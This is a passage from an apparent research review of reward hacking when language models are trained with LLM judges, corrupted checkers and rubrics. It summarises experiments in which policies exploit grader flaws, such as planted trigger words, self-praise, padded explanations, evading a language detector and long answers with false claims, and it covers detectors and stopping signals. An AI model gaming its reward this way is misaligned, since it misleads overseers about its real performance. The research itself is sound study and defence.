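| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Fell after a peak |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Fell after a peak |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict whether policies trained with it would hack the reward. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained with it hacked the reward. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement but had opposite results. The judge without distillation had learned only from the gold judge's scores, whereas the other had also learned from the gold judge's reasoning.

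One likely explanation is that distillation passed on the gold judge's way of reaching a verdict, including its weaknesses. Liu and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the gold judge provided both the reasoning and the final evaluation.

Policies trained with the smallest distilled reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak gold score than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart, and their scores then declined less, though they still declined. Using Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without further training barely improved the gold score.

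The amount of reasoning also mattered. The researchers had the gold judge reason at low, medium or high effort and trained a separate 8-billion-parameter judge on the reasoning from each level.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge earned high training rewards soonest and hacked the reward more severely than those trained with the medium-effort judge. The medium-effort judge led to higher gold scores than the low-effort judge, but lower ones on average than the high-effort judge.

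For pairwise judging, Liu and colleagues rewarded each response according to the share of the other responses in its group that it beat. A group of eight responses contains 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as with a judge that scored each response once, so they tried pairwise judging only with 8-billion-parameter judges and the Llama policy. The policy again showed severe reward hacking when trained with the non-reasoning judge and reached a high gold score when trained with the reasoning judge.

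### Opposite results for creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that policies trained with reasoning judges were usually worse than those trained with judges that answered directly. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the LitBench collection of Reddit stories and votes. It answered without reasoning and agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs.

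The gold judge labelled more pairs of stories to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to name the better story directly, and others, trained with GRPO, to reason first. These judges were then used to train policies with online DPO, in which the current policy writes two stories for each prompt and the judge picks the better one.

Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge's labels more often than direct judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak under the gold judge. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons. In five of the eight comparisons, the gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty from the sample of story comparisons, although this uncertainty did not include variation between training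 runs. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains by the end of training, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges.

Further training could make a reasoning judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. A 4-billion-parameter judge matched 79.2 per cent of the gold labels after 250 training steps and 82.3 per cent after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

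Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. Larger policies trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge declined sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, and the smaller ones at about step 460, near the end of training. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect on where the peak occurred, but they measured position by KL divergence rather than training steps. A larger policy may move further from its starting point with each step, which could explain the difference.

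The two studies had conflicting results on whether reasoning helps judges, but in both, the more successful judges worked the same way as the gold judge. Liu and colleagues used a gold judge that reasoned, and judges that had copied its reasoning led to the highest gold scores. Direct judges usually did better in Raychev and colleagues' study, where the gold judge also answered directly. The reasoning judges in that study had no gold reasoning to imitate, so they resembled the judges without distillation that failed in Liu and colleagues' study. Raychev and colleagues suggest that their direct judges may have benefited from sharing preferences with the gold judge, but they did not test this. The studies also used different training algorithms and tasks.

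A limited check with another judge did not confirm the advantage of direct judges. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared the best stories from both kinds of training on 80 prompts and picked the story from direct-judge training 42 times, close to an even split. Gold ratings could also be high despite repetition across stories. When the policy and the judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94 per cent of the stories from the best policy trained with the direct judge began with the same line. A judge that sees only two stories at a time is unlikely to detect such repetition.

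## Experiments with known errors in the reward

When the gold judge is itself a language model, its scores can rise because the policy has learned to mislead it. Mathematics, code and logic puzzles largely avoid this problem because a program can check the answers. An experimenter can train a policy on deliberately corrupted verdicts from the program, or on the verdicts of an LLM judge, and use the original program only for measurement.

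The measurement is imperfect because code that passes three unit tests may fail on other inputs, and answer checkers occasionally mark a correct answer wrong. These experiments show how a given pattern of errors affects training, but they can't show which patterns occur when judges score writing or advice.

### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the response contained no properly marked code. With a fixed probability, they reversed every test result for the whole group of 16 responses to a prompt. The table shows the best score on 90 other problems under the true tests, averaged over four to six runs. The model scored 0.487 before training.

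| Probability of reversal | Best score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.599 |

At two fixed points late in training, the loss was under one point (on a scale of 100) for noise up to 20 per cent, and about two points at 30 per cent. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and at 20 per cent noise the loss could be almost three points. The policy improved even at 50 per cent noise, where the test results contain no information about correctness. The experimenters had left the penalty for missing code intact, so the policy could still learn to finish its answers in the right format.

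Reversing the rewards of a whole group is a mild kind of noise. It changes the sign of every advantage, so with a reversal probability of p the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, the same factor as for a yes-or-no grader with both error rates equal to p. If all 16 responses fail every test, a reversal makes them all pass, and the advantages remain zero. An error on only one response in such a group does more harm, because it gives that response an advantage of √15, about 3.9. With 10 per cent noise, the best score was about 0.89 for errors on whole groups, 0.86 for errors on single responses and 0.85 for errors on single tests, although the last two figures come from only two runs each. An LLM judge's random errors probably resemble errors on single responses, so training may tolerate fewer of them than the table suggests.

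Other estimates of tolerance vary widely. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* cites work from 2025 in which randomly reversing 40 per cent of the labels did little harm, and notes that Cai and colleagues found a stronger effect. It also summarises *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), in which random reference answers made performance collapse, and wrong answers written by another language model reduced the gains. The results may differ partly because some errors persist throughout training. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt appeared, whereas a wrong reference answer produces the same error on every pass through the data.

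### Improvement under random rewards

Some policies improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper described by Gupta and Joshi, reports the best-known case. A Qwen2.5-Math model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct rewards. Rewarding format alone or wrong answers also helped. The effect did not carry over to Llama and OLMo 2 models.

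One explanation, proposed by *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), is that such training switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving answers it memorised during pretraining. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead points to the clipping rule in the training algorithm. Under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how much the policy's responses vary, and a policy whose most common answer is right becomes more accurate when its responses vary less. The paper argues against memorisation on the grounds that its training problems are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But the policy could still have memorised the test problems, and the paper acknowledges reports of contamination in MATH-500.

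A third explanation is that training brings out an ability the model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) rewarded an OLMo 2 checkpoint by coin toss and replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. The result was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern as the first OLMo 2 checkpoint, but another OLMo 2 checkpoint changed less after training on identical responses and rewards. The earlier failures on Llama and OLMo 2 may therefore be due more to the particular checkpoints and prompts than to the model families.

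These results mean that improvement in a study of noisy rewards does not by itself prove that the policy learned from the reward. A run with random rewards would show how much the policy improves without any information about correctness.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums with decimals. With an accurate checker, both improved from about 20 to about 90 per cent correct. The paper then built particular errors into the checker.

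| Error in the checker | Share of answers that were truly correct |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Rose after a longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Levelled off early |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | Levelled off early |
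| Accepts any response that names a certain programming language | Fell almost to zero |

A policy can learn to avoid false rejections and still earn reward for correct answers. When the checker rejected English responses, Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to evade the language detector. False acceptances remove the incentive to answer correctly. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every response earned the reward by about step 50, so the groups contained no differences in reward to learn from.

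The two trigger words had different results because they appeared in different kinds of response. The polite word appeared at the start of otherwise sound working, while the name of the programming language came with imitation code and an invented output. Before training, the researchers averaged the true advantage of all responses containing a trigger to predict such outcomes. Triggers that were common at the start and had a negative average led to collapse, and common ones with a positive average usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear, because training on correct answers suppressed them.

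Results were worse, especially for OLMo, when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer than when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. This was probably because the one-sided reward pushed all estimates in the same direction.

Using an accurate checker at one step in ten largely removed the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it at one step in two. The policies usually kept the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. Moya and colleagues also checked some accepted responses for correctness and used the results to adjust each update. In their experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed this trend. They also proved that no correction based on the training record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors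 without losing correct responses.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained the same model twice, changing only the checker. The task was to find a rule that explains which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car". One checker tested only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so it also accepted a list of the eastbound trains. The other renamed the trains first, so a list failed but a real rule still worked. With the first checker, the model increasingly wrote answers that failed after renaming, which hardly happened with the second.

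### A checker that rewards padding

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, came closer to open-ended work by grading explanations. In their task, a small program allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter language model must state the decision and name the features responsible for it. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the experimenters could compute which features determine each decision. They scored explanations by F1, which combines precision (the share of the named features that matter) with recall (the share of the necessary features that the explanation names).

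If three features determine a decision and an explanation lists those three and five others, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.55. A checker that tests only whether the listed features are sufficient to determine the decision gives this explanation the maximum score. The table shows the results after 150 training steps with different rewards. The true score before training was 0.731.

| Training reward | Score under that reward | True score |
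|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Whether the named features are sufficient | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall alone | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second and third rewards led the model to name more and more features. With the last reward, the model got nearly every decision right from the start, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal. Training with an LLM judge did no harm, but the judge only had to identify which features an explanation named, a much narrower task than assessing quality.

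Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two prepared explanations. The rate was 50.4 per cent for the reward based on the decision alone and 20.8 per cent for the sufficiency reward. They also considered whether the checker tended to overrate or underrate explanations, and how often its reward reached the maximum in a short trial. Together, these measures predicted the type of outcome but did not reliably predict its size. In all ten repeat runs with other models and settings, the sufficiency reward led to a lower true score than the exact reward, but the loss varied and was clearly larger than the uncertainty in only seven.

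### Biases planted in a rubric grader

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a grader for subjective tasks. In their environment, CHERRL, one LLM judge scores each response against a rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, a fixed layout and self-praise. The first judge's score is still only a proxy for quality, but the experimenters know exactly how much reward comes from the planted bias.

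They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two sets of prompts, one for instruction following and the other from HealthBench. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations, starting between step 68 and step 478. On the instruction-following prompts, it began at step 116 for the favoured words, step 301 for the layout and step 478 for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues attribute the timing to how often each feature accompanied good responses during the first 60 steps. The odds of finding the favoured words were 1.09 times as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, while the ratios for the layout and self-praise were 0.86 and 0.53. A feature that accompanies success becomes more common as successful responses do, even before the policy has learned to exploit it. The six cases fit this pattern but are too few to establish it. The researchers believe that the features in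 the two combinations without hacking were rare in responses to those prompts.

Once hacking had begun, the difficulty of producing a feature affected how quickly its exploitation spread. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required layout only 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features, and exploitation of the layout spread more slowly.

On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. Some other policies that hacked the reward lost few or no points on Arena-Hard, possibly because its judge gives higher scores to similar features.

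Because CHERRL records when hacking begins, it can also test automatic detectors. The researchers built an LLM agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking and collects evidence for its conclusion. The agent sees each step's prompts, responses and rewards but not the unbiased score, much like a developer in an ordinary training run.

### LLM judges on school mathematics

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, by a different researcher, Wang, used the errors that LLM judges make naturally. The judges had to decide whether proposed solutions to school mathematics problems were right, without seeing the correct answers. The table compares accuracy on 200 held-out problems with the share of answers the judge accepted, before training and after 150 steps.

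| Policy | Judge | Truly correct | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | OLMo 2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge produced a clear gain in accuracy. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points on a larger test. The smaller policy's gain of 2.2 points with this reward could have been chance, so the judge may not have caused its earlier lack of progress.

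These accuracy figures are for the policy's greedy answers, which it produces by always choosing the most likely next token. Answers sampled at random during training did become more accurate, by 23 points in one case. In the runs that Wang examined, the sampled answers had mostly become more like the greedy ones, which had hardly improved. A developer who tracked only the sampled answers could mistake this gain for new ability.

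Wang tested whether judge hacking depends on the gap in ability between policy and judge, as some researchers expect, using two pairs of policy-judge combinations chosen in advance. Both pairs contradicted this theory. In one, the 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the 0.5-billion-parameter policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy should therefore have taken at least as long to hack its judge, but it reached the chosen level of hacking 3.5 times sooner. The extent of hacking was more closely related to how well the judge separated right from wrong answers before training (rank correlation −0.69), but 12 combinations were too few to distinguish the two explanations statistically.

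Across model families, a judge's size was a poor guide to how often it came to accept wrong answers. With the same policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge came to accept 37 per cent of the wrong answers that it would have rejected at the start, compared with 67 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 85 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge. The wrong answers were typically fluent, and in one example every step was right except the final addition.

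### Which flaw a policy exploits first

A developer can look for flaws in a checker before training by testing it on many artificial wrong answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) did this with faulty checkers, which accepted 83 per cent of the wrong answers in mathematics, 87 per cent in tool calls and 56 per cent in code. Stricter versions accepted none. Some of the wrong answers that a checker accepts in such a test may be ones that a policy would never write.

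Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combined the two rates into a measure called exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 1 per cent of responses and passes 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of 2.3. One that appears in 4 per cent and passes 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of 6.1, so the policy should exploit it first.

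The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, seven judges that could see the correct answer, and 14 kinds of response that contain no real solution. The policy almost never wrote such responses on its own (19 in 174,760), so Lyu and colleagues taught it to write them at controlled rates before reinforcement learning. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first flaw exploited always had the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. They then recorded predictions for ten further runs and correctly identified the first flaw exploited in nine.

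Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. When most responses in a group fail, a fake that the judge accepts is one of the few successes, so its advantage is about 2.6 times as large as on easy prompts. Exposure did not predict what happened after the first exploit. In several runs, another flaw that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first as the main exploit.

The control runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation within 300 steps, so the experiments do not establish how often natural flaws of this kind cause problems. Wang's fluent errors differ in that the 3-billion-parameter judge already passed about a quarter of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training. By the same reasoning, these errors had high exposure from the first step, which would explain why hacking began so quickly.

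### Why tolerance of random noise does not carry over to biased judges

A finding that training tolerates 20 per cent noise applies only if the error rate stays at 20 per cent. In Wang's experiment with the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 27 to 86 per cent as the policy learned which ones would pass.

In the main experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, errors that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as errors that underrated them, for the same share of wrong preferences. Repeat runs confirmed that overrating did more damage, but not how much more.

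Plesner and colleagues observed the contrast within one study when they replaced the unit tests with LLM judges that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90 per cent of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. The study included only one run with each judge, and the judges also differed in other ways.

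LLM judges often accept wrong answers, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones. In another test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted meaningless short responses as correct 80.6 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's o1 did so 6.0 per cent of the time. Other judges are too strict, such as a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0 per cent of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones. Rejecting correct answers is more likely to slow training than to misdirect it, provided the policy can find some that the judge accepts.

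## Training trials with rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a series of yes-or-no verdicts. These are much like the verdicts in the experiments with known errors, except that no program can check whether they are right. Developers have used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions and in other domains without verifiable answers. Examples include *Rubric Curriculum RL* and the training of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model.

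### From criteria to a reward

Experts can write the criteria, but most training sets are too large for that, so developers usually have a language model write them. Human revision tends to make these criteria stricter. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to behave safely, compared model-written rubrics with human-revised ones on 200 training examples. The results suggest that people mainly corrected criteria that were too permissive or vague.

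Desirable criteria have positive weights and undesirable ones negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the LLM judge's marks as follows, ignoring the minus signs when adding up weights:

reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

The table shows shortened versions of four criteria from a medical dataset that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) released with *Rubrics as Rewards*. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The two responses are invented. Response A calculates the full dose of 780 units and explains why the patient should get only part of it at first, but then recommends 500. Response B recommends 150 and explains why, without showing the calculation.

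| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the full dose correctly | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why a partial dose is safer | 4 | Met | Met |
| Gives the full dose without a warning | −1 | Avoided | Avoided |
| Reward | | 10/15 = 0.67 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

The rewards are equal even though response A recommends more than three times the right dose. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) criticise weighted sums partly because different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. Their method instead treats the verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality, as some exam-scoring methods do. It estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply that criterion separates better responses from worse ones.

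### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. The researchers tried two ways of combining the criteria:

- In explicit aggregation, the judge marks every criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.
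- In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

They compared these methods with a direct score from 1 to 10 without a rubric, a score based on comparison with a reference answer, and the same generic rubric for every prompt.

The medical test was HealthBench, in which an LLM judge grades responses to 5,000 clinical conversations against about 48,000 physician-written criteria. Implicit aggregation scored up to 31 per cent higher than direct scoring on HealthBench and 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31 per cent gain could be a rise from 20 to 26 points. Explicit aggregation did somewhat worse than implicit, and the generic rubric did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

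GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so part of the 31 per cent gain may come from adapting to that grader's biases. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is stronger evidence because its questions have known answers.

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The rubric-trained policies in the table used implicit aggregation.

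| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct score | 23.9% |
| Score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounted for much of the improvement, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. The model-written rubric did as well as the physicians' rubric, even though the test used physicians' criteria.

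The details of the rubric mattered less. Removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2 per cent, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8 per cent. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfall criteria had no effect because a language model cannot easily predict which mistakes a policy will make.

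### When the grader marks criteria wrongly

Mahmoud and colleagues separated two ways rubric training can go wrong. The grader may mark a criterion as met when it is not, or the rubric may omit something that matters. To detect the first problem, they had a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 mark the same responses against the same rubrics as the training grader, so any difference in reward came from the marking.

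They first compared possible graders with the panel's majority vote on 1,000 prompts in each field. The errors are percentages of all criteria marked, so a grader's three figures for one field add up to about 100.

| Grader | Agrees: medicine | Agrees: science | Wrongly accepts: medicine | Wrongly accepts: science | Wrongly rejects: medicine | Wrongly rejects: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
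| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. With each grader, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once on 12,519 medical prompts and once on 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. Apart from the grader and the prompts, the four runs had the same settings.

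Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training grader now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If ten equally weighted criteria are newly credited and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40 per cent.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
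| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate could rise even if the policy were not exploiting the grader more, because real improvements become rarer late in training while random marking errors continue, which raises the share of bad credits. But other measurements support the researchers' interpretation. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. The exploitation rate increased similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to small models.

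HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, followed the same pattern. The medical policy trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper's text gives a quarter). With the strong grader, the score reached 31.9 per cent at step 350 and ended at 31.6. Each setting had only one training run.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong grader 80, and the weak grader 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A modest difference in accuracy before training thus accompanied a large difference in the result. The strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the credits the panel rejected in those runs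 may have been correct.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to describe why the training grader had failed in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model to sort the descriptions. The examples below are invented.

| Failure | Example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | The criterion asks for three symptoms and the response gives two | 36.0% |
| Treating something unsaid as stated | The response recommends a small dose and the grader assumes the reason | 34.6% |
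| Accepting something merely related | The criterion asks about one drug and the response discusses a similar one | 29.4% |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both. These proportions also changed little during training, which suggests that the policy produced more of the same kinds of errors instead of new ones.

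### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

The panel is too expensive to use throughout most training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore developed a signal called the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to these responses with the rubric in the prompt.
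3. Calculate it again with the rubric removed, and subtract the first average from the second.

If the average is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4 (the average without the rubric minus the average with it). The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write what it would write with the rubric even when the rubric is absent.

This works because the policy could already follow a rubric it was shown. Before training, it earned a panel reward of 0.75 on medical prompts with the rubric in view, compared with 0.25 without it. Training raised the reward without the rubric only to 0.38.

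In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing partway through training, although nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop. For the three medical policies of different sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 per cent of panel reward, while stopping at the training reward's peak would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 per cent. Choosing the wrong stopping point therefore made little difference to panel reward in these runs.

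The result is compatible with Moya and colleagues' proof that the training record alone isn't enough to determine whether a grader accepts wrong responses, because the gap adds information from outside that record about how the policy interprets the rubric. However, the gap uses responses that follow the rubric as the target, so it cannot detect a fault in the rubric.

### When the rubric leaves something out

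Mahmoud and colleagues next tested whether better grading was enough. They had the three panel models compare responses from the medical policy trained with the strong grader with those from the original policy on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4 per cent when they did not. The table shows the judges' average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

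| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for this comparison may have favoured the original policy, because the judges were told to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Human readers might weigh completeness more heavily. The difference was also much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. In science, the rating fell by 0.31 points with the strong grader and by 1.65 with the weak one.

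The researchers attribute this to the fact that most criteria reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. These criteria made up 90.2 per cent of the weight in the training rubrics, while those that required accuracy or the absence of something undesirable made up 8.6 per cent. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than to list every way it could be misleading or bloated.

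Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine that each require a particular fact and one that requires the response to contain no false statements. A short, accurate answer with four of the facts scores 5/10. A long answer with seven of the facts and one false statement scores 7/10. Further false statements do not lower the score, because the answer has already failed the only criterion that penalises them.

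The changes during training fit this explanation. The share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The trained policy met 60.4 per cent of the criteria for safety disclaimers, up from 25.6 per cent, but the judges rated its responses slightly less safe.

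When a policy met more presence criteria on a prompt, its response also tended to make more claims (correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met, so the added errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are only correlations and that changing the balance of criteria would be a better test.

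Rubric training does not always make responses longer. In *Autorubric*'s small trial on following complex instructions, average length fell by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. The rubric score in training rose for three passes through the data, then declined.

### Negative criteria and large rubric banks

Gunjal and colleagues found no measurable effect from an obvious fix, adding "pitfall" criteria that penalise bad behaviour. However, a language model had written these criteria before training, so they were not based on the policy's actual misbehaviour.

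Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, looked through early training runs for responses with suspiciously high rewards, classified the tricks the policy had used to exploit the reward, and wrote a rubric to detect reward hacking in later stages. They say that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they did not measure the effect. This defence covers only tricks that someone has noticed. Researchers could measure how well it works by planting biases in the grader.

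The defence was part of Rubicon, a system with more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both. Rubicon also changes the way scores combine:

- A veto reduces the whole reward to zero if the response fails a critical criterion. In the bicarbonate example, a veto on the dose would lower response A's reward from 0.67 to 0.
- A saturation rule gives smaller and smaller rewards for further improvement in one quality, so the policy gains more by improving its weaker ones.

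Huang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on just over 5,000 prompts. Its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5. The largest gain, 13 points, was on a benchmark that tests how well a model judges other texts. Without that benchmark, the average gain is 3.9 points instead of 5.2. The score fell from 83.6 to 81.7 on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions that a program can check.

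These figures compare the model before and after the whole procedure, so they do not show how much the size of the rubric bank contributed. Huang and colleagues report that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) raised the same starting model's average by 4.7 points on another set of benchmarks, but it used different data, rewards and training settings, so this is not a controlled comparison.

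### Revising criteria during training

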